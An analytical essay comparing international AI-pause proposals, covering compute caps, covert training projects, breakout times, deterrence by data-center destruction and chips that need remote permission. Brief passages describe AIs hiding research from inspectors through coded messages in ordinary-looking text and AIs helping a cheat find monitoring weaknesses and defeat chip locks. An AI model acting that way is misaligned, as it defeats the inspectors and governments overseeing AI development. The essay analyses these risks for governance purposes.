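According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training limit works only if dangerous models can be trained only on large, monitored clusters and if models below the limit stay harmless. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions less likely to hold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

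At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers unacceptable even if it were possible. MIRI proposes the research ban to slow this progress. The next table shows how long it would take, for different amounts of slowing, before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is as effective as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is today.

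| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to match 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 3 times | 6 years |
| A third of the current pace | 1.4 times | 19 years |
| A tenth of the current pace | 1.1 times | 63 years |

A moderately effective research ban would thus gain more than a decade. But the treaty is meant to last for decades if necessary, so the ban has to work very well, and it is the part of the treaty that the designers are least sure how to verify. The technical body's director could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either power could block approval.

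Another known gap is that a developer could split a training run among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed.

### Whether a freeze makes cheating more attractive

A secret lead is more valuable when other members comply with the treaty, as may have been the case for the Soviet biological weapons program. MIRI replies that a superintelligence would kill its makers too, but that deters only governments that believe it.

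A better reply is that a freeze also makes an advantage harder to gain. In an open race, a country that is behind can copy published methods, hire experienced people and buy better chips every year. Under the draft, a country that cheated would have to invent its own methods, using old chips and a small staff. Its models would also have to outperform the older ones that everyone could still use.

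That protection is strongest in the early years and would weaken as a covert project made discoveries that nobody else was allowed to make.

### Evidence good enough to justify an attack

The threat of force deters cheating only if other governments can find the secret project and are willing to act on what they know. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how badly governments can misjudge a country with a history of lying.

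The draft treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove what the owner intended. An undeclared data center is itself a violation, as a national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. To resolve doubts quickly, the draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and an inspection can follow.

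Someone still has to know that the building contains AI chips, and satellites are poor at identifying the small sites a cheat would prefer. MIRI would therefore put the burden of proof on the suspect. Under this approach, which it calls "verification at gunpoint," a country that can't show it has stopped dangerous work would risk losing its data centers. This would probably make most governments more cooperative. But a country accused of hiding chips would have trouble proving that it wasn't, just as Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons.

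Force is also a weak threat between the United States and China, whatever the treaty says about retaliation. MIRI mentions some alternatives to force, including switches that let each power permanently disable the other's clusters and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. The draft allows for remote shutdown but does not require such devices, though they look more important to an agreement between superpowers than the clause on military action.

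### Leaving the treaty and loosening the limit

The draft has no end date. It suggests that members might lift the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and experts agree that their methods work, but it doesn't give details. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies the neglected question of when to lift such restrictions, assuming that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement that sets a compute limit. Finke defines a relaxation condition as one that, once members meet it, lets them raise the limit.

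Such conditions affect cheating because governments expect large economic gains from AI, and a government that sees no lawful way to get them is more likely to break the rules. The compute limit is also only a rough measure of danger, so members will want to adjust it as they learn more.

Good conditions for raising the limit are hard to write. Companies that would profit from a higher limit will try to satisfy the wording without reducing the danger, while opponents will try to keep the condition from being met. For example, if members agreed to raise the limit after a few years without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it low could cause an accident.

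Finke therefore proposes that members start with a five-year agreement and set up an organization to draft the conditions in that time. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But everyone would know the expiry date, so developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last year preparing to exceed the limit, and each government would have reason to suspect the others of doing so.

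Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has bought enough chips for a training run at the legal limit but still has to build a data center. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months to build, but one company completed a frontier data center in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began could therefore be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready to train. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a right to leave.

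The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal and borrows the "extraordinary events" wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that time, the departing country must give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence. Finke's shorter notice period protects a member from falling behind, while MIRI's gives the other members time to make the departing one harmless. A great power leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first.

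Finke's figure also depends on a compute limit so high that reaching it takes a large data center. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider would need only about 1,000 H100s for a month and could probably install them in an existing building within weeks. By the same reasoning, members would need the right to leave at a few weeks' notice, which would give the other members almost no time to respond.

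## AI 2040's Plan A: supervised development and the covert rival

The MIRI draft would hold lawful AI roughly where it is until researchers know how to go further safely. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, would let lawful AI keep improving under supervision. The project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, calls its proposal Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict it, and thinks there is a 5–20% chance that anything like it will happen.

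### What the deal allows

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the first steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, puts its initial cost at a few billion dollars. The equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

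After a temporary shutdown, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume training models, but only up to a capability ceiling. The two governments raise the ceiling together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at AI about as good as the best human experts, and they put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. They can keep the ceiling there until alignment is solved.

The deal also requires companies to publish their research, including model designs and training methods, though not the finished models or their customers' conversations. Arms control agreements don't usually make each side publish its designs, although Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal at the most basic level. Regulators also steer companies toward improving AI with more computing power instead of better algorithms, because an algorithm can leak to a hidden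 laboratory and a data center can't.

Publication is supposed to help slow algorithmic progress, since a company that has to give away its discoveries has less reason to look for them. But according to a commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, one of Plan A's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

In the inequality for covert programs, Plan A is meant to raise C, the value of complying, and lower W, the gain from cheating. Complying members get AI that makes their economies grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. To gain anything, a cheat has to build better AI than everyone can already use.

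### How many chips could stay hidden

The project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval). The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both governments are competent, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone finds the chips later. In Alexander's account, inspectors trace 98.5% of chips, and the hidden 1.5% is just above the top of the project's range.

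In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The covert project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the lawful research capacity, and its share shrinks as companies build more data centers. According to one reader's account, the project is expected to reach superintelligence in about 2044, four years after the lawful developers.

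Half a million chips is not a high figure for China. Smugglers had probably brought in more than that by the end of 2025, though many of those may have failed by 2030.

### Why a hidden project would need more than a decade

A reader in the AI Futures Project's thread was baffled by that date. Without a deal, developers in the scenario reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the deal would have taken full effect. The reader couldn't see why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when everyone else has to publish their research.

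The authors' short answer is that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the covert project has very little. The longer answer is in a model of how computing power speeds up research. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), reports one estimate from it: ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress feeds on itself. As a formula,

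speed-up = (ratio of computing power)^0.7

This rule roughly shows how much the date depends on the number of hidden chips. The next table starts from the 14 years (2030 to 2044) that the branch implies for 500,000 H100e and applies the rule to other amounts. The project's own model is more detailed, so the table is only a sensitivity test.

| Hidden H100e | Share of 200 million | Years to superintelligence |
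|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 43 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6.5 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4 |

With the median stock instead of the branch's smaller one, the covert project would finish in about 2036, while lawful developers were still waiting at the ceiling. Alexander writes that even the hidden 1.5% would need "north of a decade", which is hard to reconcile with the last row. One possible reply is that a project with 1.5 million H100e would be easier to find, and AI 2040 does stress that its median doesn't yet allow for detection. But on that reply, the safety margin depends on finding the project rather than on its slowness.

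Better algorithms would also shorten the wait. Another reader pointed out that by some estimates a human brain does about as many operations per second as one H100. If so, the covert project's 1.5 million H100e could in principle run more than a million minds, but it lacks an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. AI 2040 also treats algorithms as the danger, which is why its plan is for lawful progress to come from chips. The reader then asked what would stop a secret lab from rediscovering the methods everyone else had agreed not to use.

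Plan A has no good way to keep dangerous methods from a covert laboratory. Companies publish new methods before the member governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so a covert laboratory would get the forbidden ones without having to develop them itself.

The best defense is that many improvements are hard to copy or useless at small scale. A hidden project can't easily copy a huge library of training exercises or software tuned to chips it doesn't have. One commenter guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This is compatible with Scher's evidence that many methods take few resources to discover, since those methods may still help only in very large training runs.

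Some readers would rather keep the research secret. One suggested that only researchers with security clearances should see advanced methods, and that Chinese and American officials should sit in each other's laboratories. Another replied that the two governments most capable of cheating would then both know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it without telling the other. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from criminals and small states, but would do little about the rival that Plan A is mainly designed to handle.

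### How sure inspectors could be

The authors expect the members to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they expect reliable lie detectors and monitoring that can check what chips are doing without exposing private data. But Kokotajlo, answering a different question in the same thread, put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world that pauses at expert-level AI, and said the case for Plan A did not depend on them. If the lie detectors don't arrive, the authors still think intelligence agencies would very likely notice a project of that size, though they are less sure of this. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for a long time, which is a reason for even less confidence.

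Cheating inside the audited data centers is a separate problem. According to one commenter, the plan's transparency supplement concedes that a cheat could hide research in traffic that inspectors are watching, for example by having AIs pass coded messages in ordinary-looking text. The commenter also noted that the plan sets a numerical target for verifying chips (99.99% confidence that inspectors have checked 99.9% of the computing power) but none for how much hidden research could get through. The complaint is fair, because 200 million H100e are in lawful use, and a covert project that used 1% of them would have four times as many as the one in the branch.

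### Whether a small chance is worth taking

AI 2040's Plan A gives China's covert project less than a 10% chance of victory, because the project has to stay hidden and still progress fast enough. Plan A concludes that the project would not be worth starting, in a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog.

As with the secret nuclear programs that Narang studied, poor odds alone do little to deter a covert project if the penalty for being caught is small, so Plan A also needs a large penalty.

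The same reader argued that China would win either way, because signing the deal slows American progress whether or not the covert project succeeds. This is a good reason to expect China to sign but a weaker reason to expect it to cheat, since China gets the slowdown just by signing and could lose it if the covert project were discovered.

How much China values the deal does matter, though. *AI 2040* assumes that China will be losing the race and will welcome an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique, doubts this. It puts the American lead at around eight months and notes that China is ahead in robots, batteries and electricity generation. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up anyway, they have less to gain from the deal and less to lose by breaking it. Kokotajlo granted the point but replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China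 were catching up.

### The same chips under a shutdown

AI 2040 also sketches a long shutdown of frontier development, called Plan S, and considers it a serious alternative that might even be better than Plan A. Its main objection to Plan S is that the shutdown would probably break down eventually and the race would start again.

One commenter proposed dealing with that by destroying most of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. The commenter guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to revive the agreement. Another commenter pointed to China's attempt to copy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which began around 2019 and was not due to produce working chips until 2028.

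Kokotajlo agreed that a shutdown might be as good as Plan A, but worried that hidden chips might matter much more under a shutdown. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips has little military or political value because lawful developers have so many more. Under a shutdown, the same project might be very valuable. Kokotajlo imagined the year 2040, with talks on restarting AI stalled and the world used to living without it. In this scenario, a hidden laboratory has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient over ten years, and is a few years from automating AI research.

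A covert project with 100,000 H100e would have 1/2,000 as much compute as lawful projects with 200 million, and that ratio would get far smaller as lawful capacity grew. If everyone else were shut down, the same project could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year and would be the largest AI project in the world.

The commenter was not persuaded and gave several reasons to fear covert projects less under a shutdown:

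- Governments that had just blown up their own chip factories would plainly be serious. The commenter put the chance that spies would find a covert project at over 70%, and thought that other countries would then bomb it.
- AI chips seem to last about five years in heavy use, and a hidden laboratory could not buy new ones.
- A secret superintelligence would have little to work with. Under Plan A it could try to seize part of an enormous stock of chips, robots and drones. In a world without these it would have to build them, and other countries would probably notice.

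Another participant objected to the claim that frightened governments wouldn't cheat, using a model much like the earlier one, in which each state gains by going slightly past the cap. The commenter's other arguments don't depend on that claim, and the one about chip lifetimes looks especially strong. If chips last five years, a project that needs 14 years has to replace its whole stock twice. Under Plan A, it might get a small supply of chips diverted from a booming industry, but if the industry had really been dismantled, there would be no new chips to divert.

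Kokotajlo concedes that the comparison could go either way. The outcome probably depends on how thorough the shutdown is. A country that banned large training runs but left its chip factories running would be in the worst position, because a covert project could keep getting chips and would have no lawful competitors. One commenter made a related criticism of the scenario's version of Plan S, arguing that if chip production and research continue during the shutdown, AI will advance much faster once the shutdown ends.

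### Dry tinder

Plan A's large lawful stock of chips keeps a covert project behind, but it is dangerous if a government openly breaks the deal. Davidson compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden scaffolding to study the fire.

In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The rule that slows the hidden project then works in reverse:

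| Deal fails in | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

A country that broke the deal could also use every published method that the members had banned. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to attempt a breakout, because Plan A deliberately spreads both. Each government would have a reason to break the deal first, because it would worry that another might get ahead within a week.

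The shortest times in the table are probably too short. As one reader objected, some research has to wait for results however many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week, ten thousand times the computing power allows many more experiments in that week but doesn't bring the results any sooner. Still, a breakout could take much longer than a day and finish before the other parties responded, since they needed more than four months to respond to a violation in the first section's example.

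How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion at its natural speed would almost certainly kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But without Plan A, a shortage of computing power might prevent an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction might be only 10%. In that case, Plan A would supply the missing computing power, and a failed deal would be far more dangerous than no deal.

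### Mutually assured compute destruction

AI 2040 addresses this problem by making the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States builds nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one side breaks the deal, the other cuts off its permissions and bombs its data centers, and the first side does the same in return. Putting the data centers in third countries is supposed to allow this without killing many people or starting a world war.

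Both countries keep the chips they had before the deal in storage, where they are safe from this threat. If the deal collapsed, both countries would therefore be roughly where they started.

The idea resembles "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They argued that no state could openly bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt, by quietly corrupting its training runs or, if necessary, attacking its data centers. Hendrycks complained in the AI Futures Project's thread that the scenario did not cite this work. The project apologized and promised a footnote.

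Hendrycks and colleagues think that deterrence by sabotage already exists without any agreement, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Plan A would use a treaty to make the projects vulnerable by design, which should make the threat quicker and more certain to work. But a country that punishes a violation under Plan A expects to lose its own data centers too, whereas a saboteur can cripple a rival's project and hope to keep its own, especially if nobody can prove who did it.

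### Whether anyone would carry it out

Davidson doubts that this deterrent would hold, mainly because Plan A requires the victim of a violation to attack even though the other side will strike back. In nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking.

Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040, when the scenario gives it 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If China destroys the American data centers and loses its own, each country falls back on its stored chips, of which the United States has ten times as many. China would have wrecked its economy and ended up further behind. China would attack only if its leaders still believed that an intelligence explosion was likely to kill everyone, including them.

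Destroying data centers wouldn't be enough either, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon build more. The factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to loosen export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

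Even a government willing to act might be too slow. Davidson worries that a cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, disable the switches in its chips in advance, and copy its best model to a safe place before any bombing. A third power at the frontier would make enforcement harder. If Europe got there, some of its data centers might be within reach of China but not of the United States, which would then have to rely on China to destroy them.

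Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centers, and training AIs everywhere to refuse to help attack the monitoring. A more drastic suggestion is to let highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. That would solve the problem of a hesitant president only if the evidence of a violation is clear.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues against an automatic system because it would have to decide within hours whether a new training method counts as the start of an intelligence explosion, and a mistake could destroy both economies. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but experts would disagree about whether a training method crosses that line. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve of it, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents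 yell at each other by phone until they reach an agreement. The plan has no procedure short of destruction for settling such a dispute.

The critique adds that a government might use the switch for other reasons. China could gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if it came to depend on them less than the United States did.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to give the deal and would welcome a better proposal, but that even this loose version is better than no deal. That last claim is probably true while the stock of new chips is small, but it becomes harder to defend as the stock grows, because each year a breakout would be faster and punishing it would bring greater losses.

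Davidson expects published research and new data centers to bring China close to the United States in AI. If the deal then failed and neither side carried out the destruction, China would enter the new race much stronger than before, with the advantage of its larger industry. American leaders who foresaw this might want to leave the deal early, while they were still ahead.

### Limiting compute instead

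Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly under supervision. A contributor to the scenario favors a similar variant, "Plan A*", which slows AI by heavily restricting the chip supply. The contributor thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The thread ranks it among about five plans that are competitive with Plan A.

Less computing power means a slower breakout and less to destroy. Governments may also be better at controlling chips than ideas. One commenter imagined an Indian company improving its AI with a new kind of training data. The company's regulator notices nothing odd and approves it. By the time a small, overworked American agency understands what has changed, several other companies have copied the method and no president wants a crisis over it. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress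 by more than a factor of two.

But a freeze on chips gives covert projects more help. A hidden laboratory can steal or copy a better algorithm, and its 500,000 H100e matter more if lawful developers stop adding to their own. Davidson would reduce the leaks with better security and algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or special chips. The freeze also has a safety drawback. Researchers can often follow the written reasoning of a large model built with today's methods, but the reasoning of a smaller, more efficient model might be unreadable.

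Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and argues for starting with the one that is easier to reverse. Governments that freeze the number of chips can build more later if the algorithms look dangerous. If they instead build thousands of times more chips and then find that the deterrent doesn't work, they would have to destroy those chips, and the owners would resist.

That is a good argument about breakout but a weaker one about covert projects. A hidden stock of chips is largest and newest in the first years of a deal, before inspectors have had time to find it or the chips have worn out. In those same years, Davidson's approach would have lawful laboratories working on the algorithms that a covert project most needs.

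## Speed limits on licensed clusters and the time a licensee needs to break out

Davidson would slow a breakout by freezing the number of chips. Two earlier proposals would instead let approved developers train large models but limit how fast their computers may run. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has a similar aim. Both forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and regulate work below that limit.

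### Who needs permission

| | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | License from a national regulator | Registration with a national regulator |
| Data center or cluster | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Regular remote permission above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Speed cap | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, for a running AI system |

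ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short version of the licensing plan, proposes turning existing AI safety institutes into national regulators. A developer that wants a training license must present a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down. Even a data center with the speed of about 100 H100s must track its hardware and know its customers. Companies that build on a licensed model need a third type of license, which they get automatically unless their changes make the model significantly more capable. If a developer breaks the plan's bans on dangerous capabilities, the regulator can revoke its licenses, delete its AI systems and prosecute it.

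In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre only requires developers to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP, though Koopmanschap and Barten class this threshold as licensing. Aguirre's licenses depend instead on what a system can do. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sort AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer must register a system that is strong in two of these, and needs a national authority's approval before training one that is strong in all three. Today's leading models, which carry out long tasks on their own, would probably need approval.

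Aguirre proposes separate controls on the chips. A fast-linked cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would also receive data on how the operator uses the cluster. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, though several parties could share the role. A judge could also order a dangerous training run to stop.

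### Why speed matters

A limit on total FLOP gives little warning by itself. A run that will end at 10²⁸ FLOP looks lawful until it passes 10²⁷, and a large enough cluster gets there in days. A speed cap sets a minimum time for the violation:

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁹ FLOP per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed. At 40% utilization, both times would be two and a half times as long.

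The lower thresholds have the same ratios of total compute to speed. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster just too slow to need a license would take 3.2 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount at which the developer needs a license regardless of the cluster's speed. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a cluster just too slow to need a governor would take 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

However, Aguirre's cap applies to a finished AI system in use. A model below the training limit might still become dangerous if it ran on enough chips. The cap does not directly limit the speed of a training cluster, so the 116-day figure holds only if the governor enforces the same speed limit during training. Otherwise, a company with 1.7 million H100e, OpenAI's estimated total, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a week if it could use all of them together.

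Aguirre's cap does help with a kind of breakout that involves no large training run, in which a licensee puts thousands of copies of its lawful model to work on better AI. *A Narrow Path* addresses this by forbidding the use of AI to improve AI. It limits the ban to systems produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. A reader replied in the online discussion that this still seems to cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. Developers already use AI for much of their research, so a regulator would have trouble separating forbidden work from ordinary work.

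### What shortens the time

The next table shows how quickly the margin can disappear, assuming full use of the chips and no loss of efficiency when a developer combines several clusters.

| Situation | Each cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Each cluster at 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster, starting from nothing | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| Ten clusters joined together | 116 days | 12 days |
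| One cluster, starting from a lawful model halfway to the limit | 19 months | 58 days |
| One cluster, with algorithms three times as efficient | 13 months | 39 days |
| All three changes | 19 days | 2 days |

Joining clusters is the easiest of these for a large company. By Epoch AI's estimate, Google's data center in Omaha has about 199,000 H100e, which is 20 times the cap in *A Narrow Path* and twice Aguirre's. Google could divide it into smaller clusters on paper and reconnect them later. Aguirre suggests chips that can connect only to other chips on an approved list. MIRI would count chips as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links or work on the same task. Under that definition, Google would have to spread its chips over several sites. Moving them back together could take months, since even the fastest company needed about four months to build a frontier data center.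 Laying new cables between the sites might take less time, though training over long distances is less efficient.

A lawful model shortens a breakout the way Iran's enriched uranium did, because part of the work is already done. Aguirre's accounting stops a developer from hiding this work. Further training adds to the original model's compute total, and the total for a small model trained on a larger model's output includes the larger model's total. But discarded training runs don't count, so a licensee could practice on many lawful runs, using far more than 10²⁷ FLOP altogether, before it broke out.

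Better algorithms help everyone, but a licensee can use them on the largest scale. Writing for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that existing data centers will be able to run increasingly powerful models without new construction. They cite an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. Part of that drop comes from cheaper computing. Aguirre cites a study in which image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year, and concedes that a compute limit for the most capable AI would not be useful for very long at such a rate.

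At the faster rate that MIRI cites, threefold a year, a licensee that kept adopting better methods would finish in about 16 months a run that would otherwise take 3.2 years. This estimate is rough because a developer can't always change methods partway through.

Aguirre's international agency could respond by lowering the total limit if its members agreed, but licensees could then break the limit sooner unless the agency also lowered the speed cap. If the limit fell to 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach it in 12 days. Keeping the original 116 days would require cutting clusters to a tenth of their size, and owners would probably resist splitting up data centers that were lawful when they built them. Developers would welcome a higher speed cap, but each increase would shorten breakout time in proportion.

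In the first section's example, other countries took a little over four months to respond. That is slightly longer than 116 days, so Aguirre's cap would leave no margin if the cluster ran at full speed. The cap in *A Narrow Path* would leave almost three years. But real responses can be much slower. The first UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea each took about four years. So even under the stricter cap, members need to prepare their response in advance.

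### What a licensee starts with

A cluster at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* has about 10,000 H100s, roughly the size of a hidden site that satellites might miss, so an outsider might have a cluster that is about as fast. The licensee has an advantage because it can have many such clusters, its staff know how to keep a large run going when chips fail, and its models close to the legal limit can help with the research.

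The licensee also has a lawful reason for all of this, while an outsider has to hide every purchase and every new employee, perhaps for years. A large licensee may also be hard to punish, because hospitals, banks and government offices could depend on its services by then.

Regulators have to prepare for a firm that breaks its license, a government that seizes the firm, and a government that leaves the agreement.

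| Remedy | Firm breaks its license | Government seizes the firm | Government leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator revokes the license | Works if the regulator can cut off the chips | Fails | Fails |
| Chips need permission from the same country | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Chips need permission from other countries | Works | Works until the government defeats the lock | Works only if the arrangement outlasts membership |
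| Foreign inspectors on site | Give warning | Give warning until expelled | Give warning until they have to leave |
| Liability | Deters some firms | Fails | Fails |

### When the firm breaks out

A company is the easiest violator to stop, and chips that need permission to run make it easier still if each permission lasts only a short time. A cluster at 10²⁰ FLOP per second does about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. If permission lasts a day, a firm that loses it can do less than 1% of a forbidden run before its chips stop. If permission lasts a month, the firm can do about a quarter of the run, and if it lasts four months, the firm can finish.

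The harder problem is deciding who should control the shutdown switch. One reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that a developer or cloud company would be slow to shut down its own business, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly. A chip seller enforcing the speed limit might also hesitate, since it would be cutting off a large customer. A regulator is a better choice, at least when the licensee trying to break out is a firm.

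A firm could also move its chips to a country with weaker rules. Keep the Future Human suggests locating chips by timing their replies to signed messages. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers away. A chip that had left the country would take too long to reply, and the governor could refuse it permission.

Liability is a weaker remedy. Keep the Future Human proposes making the developers and operators of highly capable, general and autonomous AI liable for the harm it causes, without proof of fault. A victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, which would give cloud providers a reason to watch their customers. Executives could go to prison for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Developers would face only ordinary liability if they stayed below a compute threshold set at no more than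 a tenth of the caps, which would also keep them further from breakout.

But a victim can sue only after some harm, and a breakout that made the firm rich might not harm anyone at first. If the breakout went as badly as Aguirre fears, there might be no court left to hear the case. ControlAI's plan is better on this point because the regulator can prosecute a violation whether or not it has caused harm.

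### When the government seizes the firm

A government might nationalize a licensed company or quietly order it to start a military project. It would then have the company's chips, staff and models, and remedies that depend on its own officials would stop working. Both designs rely on national authorities to approve training, so a government that wanted a forbidden run could replace those officials and pass a law protecting the company from lawsuits. If the governor were a chip seller in the same country, the government could order it to keep granting permission.

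Permission is still useful if other countries have to give it. Keep the Future Human mentions chips that need signatures from a minimum number of governors. Suppose ten governments can sign and a cluster needs seven signatures. Any four governments can then stop the cluster by refusing to sign, even if the host has five allies. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, one permanent member can block action against an ally. But four hostile governments could also shut down a country's lawful AI industry, so few countries with large AI industries would want to join.

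In Plan A's version, either China or the United States would eventually be able to halt the chips' work at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This would work faster against a great power, because its rival would not have to persuade anyone else, but it would also be easier to abuse.

A government would have the locked chips in its own buildings, so it could try to break the locks. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes chips whose rules several countries could set together. The chips are designed to resist tampering even by a state. Even an imperfect lock could be useful, because unlocking many chips could take a long time. If a technician needed a day to alter one chip (an invented figure), 500 technicians would need 200 days to unlock 100,000 chips, which is longer than the training run would take at full speed.

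But a software flaw could unlock all the chips at once. Leahy and Alfour describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting such flaws, so a licensee's own models may be good at breaking the locks on its chips. A country with its own chip factories could also make chips without locks, which is a reason to put foreign inspectors in the factories as well as the data centers.

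Inspectors cannot stop soldiers from taking over a data center, but the government would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would alert other countries within hours. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* includes on-site inspectors, *Keep the Future Human* does not, and neither includes challenge inspections.

Members could also agree to build the largest clusters far from cities, where other countries could destroy them with few deaths. As with Plan A's data centers in Canada and Mongolia, this would work only if somebody was willing to attack. Building a cluster abroad would also shift the risk of breakout to the host country, which could seize it.

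### When the government leaves the agreement

A government that withdraws lawfully can start a forbidden run without violating anything, which makes a response harder to organize. It can also prepare while still a member. If it trained a lawful model to 90% of the limit before leaving, it would then need only 12 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at Aguirre's speed, or 116 days at the speed in *A Narrow Path*. Finke's four months of notice would add to the warning, and the 12 months in the MIRI draft would add more, if inspectors stayed until the end.

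Aguirre's plan would be easy to leave in its early stages. It starts with an American pause on the largest training runs, which the United States could lift if other countries refused to take similar steps. Leahy and Alfour want international limits to take effect only after a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to go first. That makes joining safer, but a member might also feel free to leave once a few others had left.

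The most useful precaution is to agree at the start that a country loses permission to use the chips when its membership ends. Imported chips with foreign locks would then stop working without anyone having to collect them. A government that thought it might leave would therefore prefer to fill its data centers with domestic chips.

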